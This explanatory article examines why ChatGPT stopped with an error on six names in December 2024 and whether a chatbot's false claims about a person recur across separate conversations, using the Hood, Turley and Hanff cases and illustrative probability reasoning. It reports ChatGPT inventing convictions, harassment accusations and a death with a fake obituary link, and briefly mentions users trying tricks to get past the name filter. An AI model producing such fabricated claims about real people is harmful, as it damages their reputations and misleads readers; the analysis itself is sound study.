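# ChatGPT's blocked names and whether AI falsehoods about a person repeat

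## The blocked names of December 2024 and the question they raise

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage will continue, and it generates answers by repeating such predictions. It produces fluent prose on almost any subject, but it also produces false statements, some of them about real people. A few of those people have complained to OpenAI or threatened to sue.

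In late November and early December 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to produce one of six names: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood and Turley had complained in 2023 that ChatGPT made up damaging claims about them: that Hood had been imprisoned for bribery and that Turley had been accused of sexual harassment. If OpenAI blocked their names for that reason, it presumably thought the falsehoods could return. This raises the factual question of whether a false claim about a given person is an accident of one conversation or will be repeated to the next person who asks.

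### How users found the names

On 26 November 2024, a Reddit user asked in the site's ChatGPT forum why nobody could use the name David Mayer. The post drew more than 550 comments within a week, several from people who had tried the name and got the same error. Hamilton (2024), in *ChatGPT "David Mayer" Glitch*, reconstructed what followed day by day for the reference site Know Your Meme. On 30 November, a post on X with two screenshots brought the story to a much larger audience. The poster wrote that people had tried ciphers, riddles and tricks without success. Later that day, another Reddit user found that "Jonathan Zittrain" caused the same error, and on 1 December that user listed four more names.

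Hood is an Australian mayor, Turley a law professor at George Washington University, Zittrain a law professor at Harvard, Faber a news anchor at the American channel CNBC, and Scorza an Italian data protection lawyer. "David Mayer" referred to nobody in particular. Users guessed that it meant David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family, or a theatre historian who had died in 2023. De Rothschild denied having asked for anything.

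Reporters then ran their own checks. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, typing "David Mayer", "Jonathan Zittrain" or "Jonathan Turley" anywhere in a message, even partway through a conversation about something else, produced the errors "I'm unable to produce a response" and "There was an error generating a response." The chat then ended, and the user had to open a new window to continue, according to Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (2024). Sometimes ChatGPT had already begun an answer, and The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) described how it erased that text and showed the error instead.

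The error occurred regardless of what the user wanted to know. In one screenshot that Hamilton reproduced, a user asked ChatGPT only to greet whatever name came next. It greeted John Doe but broke off at David Mayer. The user did not have to type the name, either. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard research centre that Zittrain directs, quoted him as saying that the failure came with any question "for which my name is the answer". On the forum LessWrong, in the thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, a participant asked about a Chechen militant who had used "David Mayer" as an alias. ChatGPT wrote the man's real name repeatedly, but stopped with an error after it started on his aliases. A second attempt got further.

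At least one of the blocks existed long before they became public. Ars Technica's reporters ran into the Hood block in mid-2023 while covering his dispute with OpenAI, according to the site's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* gives a similar date, saying that a reader pointed out the block about a month after Hood threatened to sue. OpenAI may also have filtered a seventh name, that of the privacy campaigner Alexander Hanff. In 2023 Hanff complained that ChatGPT was telling people he had died, and *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) reports that OpenAI responded with what he took to be a filter on his name. None of the lists from December 2024 includes him.

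The blocks affected ChatGPT but not the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model directly. Ars Technica found that all the names worked through the API, so people could still test the underlying model with them.

### What OpenAI said, and what later tests found

OpenAI gave two explanations within a few days, and The Wall Street Journal reported both. The company first said there "may be instances" in which ChatGPT withholds certain information about people to protect their privacy. It then said, about Mayer specifically, that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of responses. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) attributed the privacy statement to a spokesman, Metin Parlak, who added that the company did not comment on individual cases. The article also reported that the tool had flagged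 Mayer's name for privacy protection.

The two statements are consistent. OpenAI had a tool that marks names for privacy reasons, and it said the tool had made an error in Mayer's case. Neither statement mentions false claims about anybody or explains the other five names.

OpenAI promised a fix on Tuesday 3 December, but some users already had it. Techdirt found on Monday that "David Mayer" worked again. Reports from early Tuesday still described the error, so the change may have reached users at different times, or the reporters may have tested before it. The other five names still failed that week, according to The New York Times and The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. On 16 December, Turley (2024) complained in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that the system's own mistake had made his name trigger the error.

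There is little evidence from after that month. In April 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against what it regards as censorship by technology companies, asked ChatGPT "Who is Jonathan Turley?" several times and got "I'm unable to produce a response" each time. The same testers received a long answer about Nina Jankowicz, who had headed a short-lived disinformation board in the Biden administration. The test shows only that the Turley block was still in place more than four months after the press had reported it, though the group read the result as political bias. No 2025 test of Hood, Zittrain, Faber or Scorza has been found, nor any 2026 test of any of the five names, so it is unknown whether they still stop ChatGPT.

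### Why one question can get different answers

Two newspapers also asked ChatGPT about the Mayer error once the name worked again. It replied to The New York Times that it was not sure what had happened, and to The Independent with a list of possible causes, including "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets". Neither answer is evidence about the block, because a language model does not ordinarily have access to a record of what an external filter has done. The reporters probably worded their questions differently, but identical wording can also produce different answers because of how these models generate text.

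A language model builds its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Binns and Edwards observe that this random selection, called sampling, makes any single answer unpredictable, so the same question may bring up personal data about one person, about another, or about nobody.

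Suppose that a councillor retired in the ordinary way, but that when a user asks why she left office, the model falsely writes that she resigned after a conviction. It must then name the offence. If it gives "fraud" a probability of 90 per cent, "bribery" 6 per cent and "perjury" 4 per cent, two people whose answers reach this point will read the same offence about 82 per cent of the time (0.90² + 0.06² + 0.04²). If it spreads its probability evenly over twenty offences, they will read the same one only 5 per cent of the time. The model chooses at random in both cases, so a falsehood produced by sampling can still repeat, and how often it does depends on how the model distributes its probability.

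The useful measure is the repeat rate, the share of separate answers to the same question that contain a given false claim. Even a low rate can matter. At 2 per cent, a person who asks twice to check has only a 1 in 2,500 chance of seeing the claim both times, and will naturally assume that a single appearance was an accident. But if a hundred people ask once each, the chance that at least one sees it is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

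The repeat rate also depends on what counts as the same claim. Suppose a fraud conviction appears in 90 per cent of the model's answers, and 30 per cent of those answers date it to 2009. The fraud claim then has a repeat rate of 90 per cent, while the claim of a 2009 fraud conviction has a rate of 27 per cent. The first figure is surely the relevant one for the councillor's reputation, because readers will think no better of her if the year is different. A study that compared answers word for word would miss the repeated fraud claim.

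A confabulation, commonly called a hallucination, is a false statement that a language model makes up and presents as fact. Ars Technica uses "confabulate" in this broad sense when it describes ChatGPT's tendency to make up answers about people on whom it has too little information. Some researchers use the word only for errors that change arbitrarily from one answer to the next. Under that definition, a falsehood that appears in every answer is not a confabulation. A reader who took a finding about confabulations in this narrow sense to cover every made-up statement would conclude that such statements never repeat. The text below uses the broad sense unless it says otherwise.

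### Four ways for a falsehood to come back

The clearest case is a repeated falsehood, where the same model makes the same false claim about the same person in separate conversations. The conversations have to be separate because, within one conversation, the model's earlier answer is part of the text it continues from. If a chatbot repeats an accusation when the user challenges it, that doesn't show whether another user would get the same accusation.

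Strangers asking about a person also word their questions differently. Binns and Edwards point out that small changes in the input to a language model can lead to quite different output, so nobody can clear a person's name by testing every possible question. A claim might come up reliably for one phrasing and hardly ever for another. They also warn that a court order against a website that published a chatbot's libel would not stop the chatbot from repeating it in response to other prompts. They raise such repetition as a possibility and do not measure how often it happens.

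A model may also produce a different falsehood about a person each time. In the second version of the councillor's case, every answer that gets as far as the conviction is false, although no single offence has a repeat rate above 5 per cent. Someone who counted repeats would call each accusation a fluke, even though she is convicted of something in every one of those answers. If she sent OpenAI a notice (a message telling the company which output was false) about the fraud, it would deal with one accusation in twenty.

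The same claim may also appear in a different system, either a later version of the model or another company's product. Turley (2023) recounts in *Defamed by ChatGPT* that when The Washington Post looked into the accusation against him, it found that Microsoft's Bing repeated it. This is limited evidence because Bing ran on GPT-4, which is also an OpenAI model, rather than on a model Microsoft had trained separately. Bing's chatbot could also use retrieval, which means looking up web pages while answering, so it may have picked up the accusation from something already published about it. It would be much stronger evidence if two systems made up the same claim independently, and a test for that has to exclude retrieval.

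Questions also differ in whether they name the person, as "Who is Jonathan Turley?" does. The accusation against Turley came from a question that did not name him. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors was a problem at American law schools and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. Turley (2023) reports that the fourth example named him and quoted a Washington Post article that does not exist.

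With a question of this second kind, the chance that an answer contains the falsehood is the chance that the name comes up multiplied by the chance that the claim follows once it has. These two chances can differ widely. Any professor named in answer to Volokh's question would appear as a harasser, so whether the falsehood repeats depends mostly on whether the model picks the same professor again out of the thousands it could name. "Who is Jonathan Turley?" already contains the name, so the falsehood repeats only if the model brings up harassment unprompted. A high rate on one question is therefore no guide to the rate on the other, and a man who checks his reputation by typing in his own name may find nothing wrong while the chatbot keeps naming him to strangers as an example of a harasser.

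## What the list of blocked names can and cannot prove

The blocks are good evidence of repeated falsehoods only if OpenAI blocked the names because of complaints about made-up claims and because it expected those claims to come back. Two of the six men are known to have complained. OpenAI's expectations are much harder to establish, because it has explained only Mayer's block.

### The evidence for each name

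The link between a complaint and a block is strongest for Brian Hood. ChatGPT was blocking his name within months of his threat to sue. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements about him, and the first filter on a name may date from then. The press reports mention no other event that could have prompted this block.

Jonathan Turley's complaint is equally well documented, but it is less clear why his name was blocked. He told 404 Media that he had filed no lawsuit and that OpenAI had never contacted him. If his complaint led to the block, OpenAI must have learned of it from the press or someone else. The reports from December 2024 don't establish when the block began, so unlike in Hood's case, the dates can't support the link.

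Guido Scorza probably got onto the list through a data-protection request. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a limited right to have a company correct or erase personal data about them. Scorza sits on the board of Italy's data protection authority, and The Wall Street Journal says he regularly tests data-protection rules on himself. Techdirt reports that he posted on X in 2023 about using these rules to delete the data ChatGPT had on him, and infers that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. SiliconANGLE's *Who is David Mayer?* (2024) says the post explained how EU users in general could make such a request. Neither article reproduces a request from Scorza or a reply from OpenAI, or mentions a false claim about him.

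Jonathan Zittrain is not known to have made a complaint. He said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him, and told The New York Times that he had noticed the block a while earlier and didn't know why it existed. He has lectured on the "right to be forgotten", the European rule under which people can have search engines remove certain links about them, but that isn't evidence that he has used it. Techdirt speculated that the block might be connected to a book he was writing about AI agents.

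There isn't even a plausible explanation for the block on David Faber's name. Techdirt again guessed at a GDPR request. The CNBC anchor may not be the David Faber OpenAI had in mind. A TechCrunch article quoted in Mind Matters' *Why does OpenAI’s ChatGPT crash at the name “David Mayer”?* called the men it described only the "most prominent owners" of the names.

OpenAI said David Mayer's name was on the list by mistake. The company would not tell The New York Times whether the mistake was related to the theatre historian, whose name a Chechen militant had used as an alias. The Wall Street Journal thought the banking heir was an unlikely target because ChatGPT readily answered questions about "David de Rothschild". Nobody is known to have complained that ChatGPT made up a claim about any David Mayer.

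That leaves documented complaints for two of the six names, though the public record sometimes suggests more. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, filed the story as *Incident 855*, under a title that begins "Names Linked to Defamation Lawsuits". Hood had threatened to sue for defamation, but Turley had filed no suit, and the December reports mention no defamation suit against OpenAI by the other four.

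### Names that worked normally

A defamation suit was not enough to get a name blocked. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT claimed that he had embezzled money, but when Ars Technica tried his name, ChatGPT wrote it without trouble.

Reporters also checked a connection between the two law professors. The New York Times's copyright complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft cited work by both Turley and Zittrain, along with thousands of other articles. Ars Technica and 404 Media each tried the names of other cited authors and got no errors. Neither reported how many names it tried, but the results rule out a filter on everyone the lawsuit cites.

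These results also count against the claim that OpenAI erases people who criticise it. The American cartoonist Ted Rall makes that accusation in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*. He had written an opinion column in 2023 about ChatGPT libelling him, and later found that it would not produce his name. But Walters was fighting OpenAI in court, and his name was not blocked. Nor were the names of the cited authors whom the reporters tried, although the newspaper was also suing OpenAI. Turley, who had as much reason to be angry as Rall, saw no "dark corporate conspiracy or robot retaliation". He thought erasure was the default after "egregious, potentially expensive errors".

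Walters's case does not show whether ChatGPT would repeat the false embezzlement claim. Ars Technica tested whether ChatGPT would write his name, which it could do with or without adding the claim. OpenAI may have left his name unblocked because it thought a repeat was unlikely, had dealt with the claim in some other way, or did not want to change anything while the case was in court.

### Reasoning from a block to a repeated falsehood

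The argument for repetition is that a block makes ChatGPT worse, so OpenAI would need a reason to keep one. ChatGPT fails to answer when a blocked name comes up, even for users asking about somebody else with that name. If the falsehood had been an accident of one conversation, the block would cause these failures without preventing anything. OpenAI kept Hood's name blocked for about a year and a half, and still had not lifted the block when the press wrote about it, so it must have thought the false claim might return.

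This argument is reasonable, and it probably does show that OpenAI did not regard the risk as zero, but a very small risk would have been enough to justify the block. Suppose, for illustration, that another appearance of the claim would cost OpenAI $500,000 in legal expenses, while the block costs it $500 a year in annoyed users. The block is worth having if the chance of another appearance is more than 1 in 1,000 per year. If users ask about the man 10,000 times a year, a repeat rate of one in ten million reaches that level. Someone who tested the model with a few hundred questions would almost certainly not see the claim, even though the block would make financial sense.

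Blocking Hood's name may have caused almost no inconvenience. Few people outside his town have reason to ask about him, and the block drew little attention until users went looking for other blocked names in late 2024. A company can leave such a rule in place for years simply because nobody has a reason to review it.

SiliconANGLE reports that Hood dropped his legal action after GPT-4, a newer OpenAI model, no longer produced the defamatory answers. If that is right, the block outlasted the problem that prompted it, at least in that model. OpenAI may have worried that the claim would resurface in another form, or it may never have gone back to check.

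The blocks on Hood's and Turley's names are also as compatible with varying falsehoods as with repeated ones. If ChatGPT gave the same false claim about a person every time, OpenAI could in principle filter out that claim and let everything else about the person through. A filter on the whole name is more useful when the next falsehood is unpredictable. It would stop a false claim of a bribery conviction today and of a fraud conviction tomorrow, without anyone having to list either. Such a filter would suit the councillor in the earlier example well, since the supposed offence changes each time. So even if OpenAI blocked Hood and Turley because it expected more falsehoods about them, it may have expected new ones.

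### Liability, privacy requests and mistakes

OpenAI could also have blocked a name for reasons that have little to do with how often a claim comes up, such as fear of liability. If a false claim appears again after somebody has reported it to the company, the repeat may look worse in court than the original did. Sandra Wachter, who studies the ethics of technology at Oxford, told The New York Times she could imagine that legal trouble was a consideration behind some of the blocks. The Wall Street Journal wrote that OpenAI "may well" have banned Turley's name to keep the issue from happening again.

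The liability explanation overlaps with the argument that the falsehoods repeat, since a company has nothing to fear from a claim that cannot recur. But a company worried about liability would choose names by how damaging the claim was, how likely the person was to sue and how much publicity the case had received, while one worried mainly about accuracy would start with the most frequent falsehoods. Hood and Turley fit the liability explanation well, since both were public figures falsely accused of serious misconduct. Walters fits it badly, because he did sue and ChatGPT still wrote his name.

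Privacy requests and complaints about falsehoods can overlap. Under the 2026 version of OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people can ask the company to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers if they think it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. A man whom ChatGPT has falsely called a criminal can therefore file his complaint as a privacy request. When OpenAI said it sometimes withholds information to protect people's privacy, it may have been describing the same cases that the press described as defamation complaints. Scorza may have asked for removal because ChatGPT had something wrong about him, or because he wanted to see what OpenAI would do.

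An earlier case shows how a complaint about accuracy could end in a name block. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form*, OpenAI refused a complainant's request, claiming it could not correct the data without affecting its ability to filter everything about him. Blocking requests with his name was possible, according to the article, but too cumbersome as a lasting solution. If OpenAI could not correct one detail, blocking the name was the crude option left, whether the detail appeared in every answer or in one of a thousand.

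Nothing on OpenAI's current help page suggests that the company has to find out whether a falsehood repeats. Applicants must supply links to particular chats, reasons for removal and proof of identity. OpenAI then weighs factors such as the person's role in public life, the sensitivity of the information and the harm if it keeps appearing. The listed factors do not include how often the falsehood repeats. OpenAI also warns that it cannot independently investigate disputed facts. Its procedures may have been different in 2023, but under the current ones a single well-chosen chat could be enough for a request to succeed. A successful request would therefore not be evidence that OpenAI had tested whether the falsehood repeats.

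OpenAI has admitted that it blocked one of the six names, Mayer, by mistake, and explained that a tool had "flagged" it. This matters for the argument about costs, because if software can put a name on the list, a block need not mean that anyone judged it worthwhile. But OpenAI unblocked Mayer within days of the press reports and left the other five names blocked while reporters were asking about them. That makes it less likely that all five were mistakes too, though Zittrain knows of no reason for his block, and it might well be another mistake.

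### Does anyone know why OpenAI blocked the names?

Benj Edwards (not the Edwards of Binns and Edwards) claimed in the headline of his Ars Technica article that "we know why" the names stop ChatGPT. Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, called that claim false in an article he published at about the same time. He thought Edwards had little more than the same speculation as everyone else.

Edwards replied in the comments under Masnick's article that the names were on a hard-coded filter. He wrote that the filter dated from April 2023, after the settlement with Hood, and existed to stop ChatGPT from making up information about people. He added that OpenAI read all of his articles, knew of his reporting on the subject and had not disputed it.

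The article was more cautious than its headline or the comment. It described April 2023 as "possibly" the date of the first name filter, and the other names as "likely" filtered because of complaints. Its argument was that the filter began with Hood, who had complained of a falsehood, so the later names were probably added for the same reason. That is plausible for Turley. It is less plausible for Scorza, for whom there is a better explanation, and it is wrong for Mayer if OpenAI told the truth. OpenAI's silence is almost no evidence, because the company does not comment on individual cases and would presumably have stayed silent whether Edwards was right or wrong.

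Masnick was right that nobody outside OpenAI knew the reason for the list as a whole. But he was not much more careful, since he also had no statement from OpenAI when he attributed the blocks to a wish to avoid "nuisance legal threats". The two men hardly disagree about Hood. Both think OpenAI blocked his name because of his complaint, and a company might easily want to prevent false statements in order to avoid legal threats.

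Neither account settles whether ChatGPT repeats the same falsehoods about a person. Even if Edwards is right about every name, the filter might exist to catch false claims that differ from one answer to the next. The claim that alarmed OpenAI's lawyers might also appear in half of all answers, even if Masnick is right.

### How much a block should change one's mind

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new information, shows how strong a block is as evidence. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody outside OpenAI has the real ones.

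Imagine 200 people who have each complained to OpenAI about one false claim. In 100 cases the claim repeats when others ask, and in the other 100 it does not. Somebody who picks a complaint at random should therefore begin with even odds. Now suppose that OpenAI blocks the name in 30 per cent of the cases where the falsehood repeats and in 20 per cent of the cases where it does not. It blocks 30 names from one group and 20 from the other, 50 in all, and the falsehood repeats in 30 of those 50 cases. In symbols, with R for "the falsehood repeats" and B for "OpenAI blocks the name":

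P(R | B) = (0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.60

Learning that OpenAI has blocked the name raises the probability of repetition only slightly, from 50 to 60 per cent. The 20 per cent covers blocks with causes other than repetition, such as fear of a lawsuit, a privacy request or a mistake. If those causes are equally common in both groups, they also account for 20 of the 30 blocks in the group where the falsehood repeats, and repetition caused only 10 of the 50 blocks.

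The effect of a block depends on the starting probability and on the ratio between the two blocking rates, here 1.5 to 1. If OpenAI checked every complaint by asking the question many times and rarely blocked a name unless the claim came back, the rates might be 30 and 3 per cent, and a block would raise the probability that the falsehood repeats from 50 to 91 per cent. If OpenAI ignored repetition, the rates would be equal and the probability would stay at 50 per cent. Someone who thinks that only a fifth of the disputed falsehoods repeat should move from 20 to about 27 per cent on learning of a block, and would still think repetition unlikely.

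The same figures apply to Walters, whose name is not blocked. OpenAI leaves 70 names unblocked in the group where the falsehood repeats and 80 in the other, so the lack of a block lowers the probability of repetition from 50 to about 47 per cent. Anyone who treats Hood's block as strong proof of repetition should also treat Walters's lack of one as fairly strong evidence against it, and few people would want to conclude that just because ChatGPT can write his name.

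The blocks on Hood and Turley overlap as evidence about whether such falsehoods tend to repeat in general. The same company made both decisions, possibly under one policy, and a policy of blocking anyone whose complaint reached the newspapers would have produced both blocks whatever the model did. If each block counted as separate evidence with the ratio of 1.5, the two together would raise even odds to about 69 per cent (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.69). Because they overlap, the true figure is probably closer to 60.

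### Who could get onto the list

Calculating the real blocking rates would require knowing how many people complained and what happened to each of them. The list contains only names that OpenAI blocked and that users then discovered, so OpenAI could have blocked the names of half of all serious complainants or one in ten thousand. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) gives 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024, but that total covers requests to delete users' data in general, so it doesn't show how many people objected to a false claim.

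People also have to discover a falsehood before they can complain about it, and repeated falsehoods are easier to discover. Suppose ChatGPT sometimes makes a false claim about each of 1,000 people, with a repeat rate of 50 per cent for half of them and 1 per cent for the rest. If each person asks about themselves once, about 250 people in the first group will see the claim, but only about 5 in the second. About 98 per cent of those who could complain would therefore have a falsehood that repeats often, although such falsehoods affect only half of the 1,000. In this example, a complaint is far better evidence that a falsehood repeats than any block that follows. But complaints are poor evidence about falsehoods in general, because people mostly don't see the rare ones.

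A prominent person is likely to hear about even a rare falsehood. If a false claim about a law professor appears in only 1 per cent of answers, but hundreds of strangers ask about the professor, at least one of them will almost certainly see it. That stranger may tell the professor, who can then write about it in a newspaper that OpenAI reads. A private person may hear only about a frequent falsehood, and then has to get the company's attention. The people reporters could link to the blocked names were mostly prominent, so their complaints, where they made any, are weak evidence of how often falsehoods about private people repeat.

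OpenAI had published no list of blocked names, so users could find them only by typing a name and seeing whether the error appeared. They naturally tried the names of critics, litigants and others with a known grievance. Complainants would therefore have been overrepresented among the names found, even if OpenAI had blocked most names for other reasons. If OpenAI had blocked a retired teacher's name after a quiet privacy request, the block could remain unknown, because hardly anybody would type her name, and those who did might take the error for an ordinary fault.

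Rall's case shows that the December lists are incomplete. He was on none of them, although his 2023 complaint in a national newspaper should have made him an obvious candidate. His first account of the block, *I Have Been Un-personed by ChatGPT*, was online by early February 2025, and a reader of his later article got the same error on typing his name. Either OpenAI blocked him after the publicity or the people compiling the lists never thought of him. He found the block because he looked for himself in ChatGPT, and other people read about it because he has a column. Complainants whose names still work have much less to write about, and Walters is a known exception only because a reporter thought to try his name.

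## Reported cases: did the same falsehood come back?

The complaints are better evidence of repetition than the blocks, because in some of them several people asked about the same person and reported the answers. Nearly all the accounts come from the person harmed, their lawyers or journalists, and the companies have confirmed very little. Journalists tried to reproduce some of the false claims, mostly without success, but they usually tried after the company had learned of the complaint.

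### Brian Hood's prison sentence

Other people found the bribery claim before Hood did. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reports that members of the public told him about it, while the South China Morning Post says friends and colleagues did. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, several people told him in November 2022. That date is probably wrong, since ChatGPT opened to the public only on the last day of that month, and Reuters says he was elected that month. Hood then questioned ChatGPT himself and got the same accusation. If the people who warned him had each asked ChatGPT separately, rather than passing on one person's screenshot, the claim appeared in at least three conversations.

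Two versions of the falsehood about Brian Hood are in print. TechRadar's *Can AI be sued?* (2023) reproduces an answer, first published by the Sydney Morning Herald, to the question "What role did Brian Hood have in the Securency bribery saga?" Securency was one of two banknote companies at the centre of the scandal, and Hood had worked for the other, Note Printing Australia. In this answer, Hood faced three counts of conspiracy to bribe officials in Indonesia and Malaysia and one count of false accounting, pleaded guilty in 2012, and was sentenced to two years and three months in prison. *Ground-breaking AI defamation case* (Kelly, 2023) summarises the version given by his lawyers. In that version, the countries also include Vietnam, Hood pleaded guilty to two counts of false accounting, and the sentence was 30 months.

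ChatGPT must therefore have written at least two different answers. Both contain the falsehood that would damage Hood's reputation, that he pleaded guilty and went to prison, but the counts, the countries and the length of the sentence differ. However, the Herald's question already connected Hood with the bribery case, and neither answer shows what ChatGPT wrote when somebody simply asked who Brian Hood was.

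Hood told Kelly that no website had ever accused him of such things. TechRadar quotes Geoff Webb, a data scientist at Monash University, as saying that chatbots both repeat falsehoods from their training text and invent new ones. Webb could not tell which had happened here. If Hood is right, ChatGPT invented the conviction, but the scandal was real and had led to charges, guilty pleas and AU$21 million in fines. Hood was the whistleblower. ChatGPT got many of the names, dates and places right but gave him the wrong role. That may be why the accusation was fairly stable.

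At least four publications tried to get ChatGPT to repeat the claim in April 2023, and all four failed. In Ars Technica's test, quoted by Above the Law (2023), ChatGPT answered that Hood "has not served any prison time" and that it had no information about a bribery charge. TechRadar asked GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT, a series of questions on 6 April and did not get the accusation. Gizmodo's *Australian Mayor Threatens to Sue OpenAI for Defamation by Chatbot* reports several rounds of questions, in which ChatGPT described Hood as the whistleblower but wrongly called him a former agent of Securency and understated the number of convicted officials. When Crikey, an Australian news site, asked about the scandal, ChatGPT replied that it knew of nothing connecting Hood with Note Printing Australia, which was also wrong.

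Ars Technica and TechRadar both suspected that OpenAI had already corrected the answers. The company had received the lawyers' notice on 21 March, so it had about two weeks to do so. The publications could also have failed to reproduce the claim partly by chance. If each of the four had received just one relevant answer, all four would have missed a claim with a 50 per cent repeat rate about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴), and one with a 20 per cent rate about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). They received more answers than that, so a high repeat rate in the versions they tested is unlikely. But Ars Technica asked directly whether Hood had served time in prison, and a model that denies a claim in answer to a direct question may still make the claim in answer to an open one.

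The publications may not all have tested the same model either. VOA's *Mayor in Australia Ready to Sue over Alleged AI Chatbot Defamation* (2023) reports that a new version of ChatGPT correctly described Hood as a whistleblower, but his lawyers insisted that the defamatory material still existed. Both claims could be true, because OpenAI was offering GPT-4 to subscribers alongside the older model. On 17 April, Sands's *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (2023) still said in the present tense that ChatGPT called Hood a convict, but the article describes no new test.

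Accounts of how the dispute ended also conflict. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within Hood's 28-day deadline, which ran until 18 April 2023. *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) reports that the two sides quietly settled a lawsuit, and cites Hood's lawyer as confirming that OpenAI had agreed to remove the false content. But Hood never sued: "I did not launch court action," he told the Herald, in an interview reported by Gizmodo Australia. The two sides may still have settled the claim he had threatened to bring.

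Hood gave a less friendly account to The Courier, a newspaper in his region, saying that OpenAI ignored his lawyers' letter and, after several reminders, replied aggressively, relying on its disclaimer about accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with an agreement within 28 days. Hood said he gave up mainly because a case would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. He also doubted that he could show how many people had read the claim. *Test case tanks* (Wilding, 2024) also discusses this difficulty. The lack of any count of the false answers mattered to Hood himself because the damages he could expect depended partly on how many people had seen them.

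The Courier also reports that OpenAI corrected Hood's role in the updated version of ChatGPT and made the older version return an error message when users asked about his past. The reports of a correction and of a filter may therefore both be accurate, each for a different version. Sands quotes Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, who explains that changing one falsehood is hard because what a model has learned is hidden in "huge lists of numbers". The error message avoided that problem, but people using the older version could no longer find out whether the model would still generate the false claim that Hood had gone to prison.

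### Jonathan Turley and Volokh's question

Turley's case is easier to follow because several people repeated Volokh's question about harassment at law schools within days. For *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023), Washington Post reporters put the exact question to ChatGPT and Bing. Business Insider's *ChatGPT reportedly made up sexual harassment allegations against a prominent lawyer* (2023) describes an attempt to replicate the answers on the same two products. The College Fix's *ChatGPT makes up stories to accuse professors of sexual misconduct* reports the results of the publication's own test and one by Volokh.

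| Who asked | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Volokh, original question | ChatGPT | Five examples, one of them accusing Turley |
| Volokh, another run | ChatGPT | No names or specific examples |
| The Washington Post | ChatGPT, free version | Refusal |
| The Washington Post | Bing | Accusation against Turley, citing his own article among the sources |
| Business Insider | ChatGPT | Refusal |
| Business Insider | Bing | No response |
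| The College Fix | ChatGPT | Five accusations against professors, apparently all invented |

Only one of the five ChatGPT attempts is known to have produced the accusation against Turley. The repeat rate can't be taken as one in five, because three attempts ended without any names and we don't know which professors ChatGPT would have chosen. In the Post's test, ChatGPT refused, saying that an answer would violate a content policy. OpenAI may have tightened its restrictions after Volokh's discovery, or ChatGPT may have refused such questions some of the time anyway.

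The College Fix's result is more informative because ChatGPT did name people. The article does not mention Turley among the five, and surely would have if he had been one of them, since his complaint prompted the test. ChatGPT had made the same kind of false accusation against other people. Volokh told the Post that three of the five examples in his original answer also appeared to be false, and Turley wrote that ChatGPT had accused two other law professors without basis. ChatGPT therefore falsely accused professors in both answers that gave names, but it accused Turley in only one of them.

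A reader's comment under Turley's 2023 article suggests that the details of the accusation could change as well. The anonymous reader had asked ChatGPT to explain the sexual harassment claims against Turley. According to the comment, ChatGPT replied that a former paralegal at George Washington University had sued him in August 2021 over unwanted physical contact and retaliation. The reply didn't mention the student, the trip to Alaska or the Washington Post article from the first accusation. Nobody has verified the exchange, and the question assumed that harassment claims existed. If the exchange is genuine, almost all the details ChatGPT added were different from those in the first accusation.

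The model distorted a real bribery case involving Hood, but there was no real harassment case involving Turley. That may explain why the published versions of Hood's story are much closer to each other than those of Turley's. This is only a guess from two cases, and the questions asked also differed.

### Alexander Hanff's death

Hanff's case is the best of the early ones for judging repetition, although it drew much less attention. He describes it in The Register's *ChatGPT should be considered a malevolent AI and destroyed* (2023). Hanff had never used ChatGPT when a colleague showed him an answer in which it made things up about the colleague. He first asked it, "Please tell me who is Alexander Hanff". The first three paragraphs of the answer summarised his career correctly but gave the wrong year and place of birth. The fourth said he had died in 2019.

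Hanff asked how he had died, how ChatGPT knew and which media had reported it. ChatGPT listed well-known outlets and gave a link to a nonexistent obituary in The Guardian. These answers do not count as repetitions because they came from the same conversation. But after Hanff posted about this on social media, several other people asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Hanff, it told each of them that he was dead and that several media outlets had published his obituary.

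The question was neutral and did not mention death, crime or any other damaging subject. The free version of ChatGPT did not search the web at the time, so it cannot have picked up the claim from Hanff's post. Hanff searched the internet for days and found no article with any hint of his death. An error that appeared in one answer in a thousand would be unlikely to turn up for several people who asked at about the same time. The model probably had a substantial chance of making the claim whenever someone asked who Hanff was.

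This evidence still rests on his summary of what others told him. People who received a correct biography had less reason to write to him, and some may have worded their questions differently after reading the post. It is also unclear how closely the answers agreed, for instance on the year of death. But the central claim is so simple that readers could hardly have confused one version of it with another.

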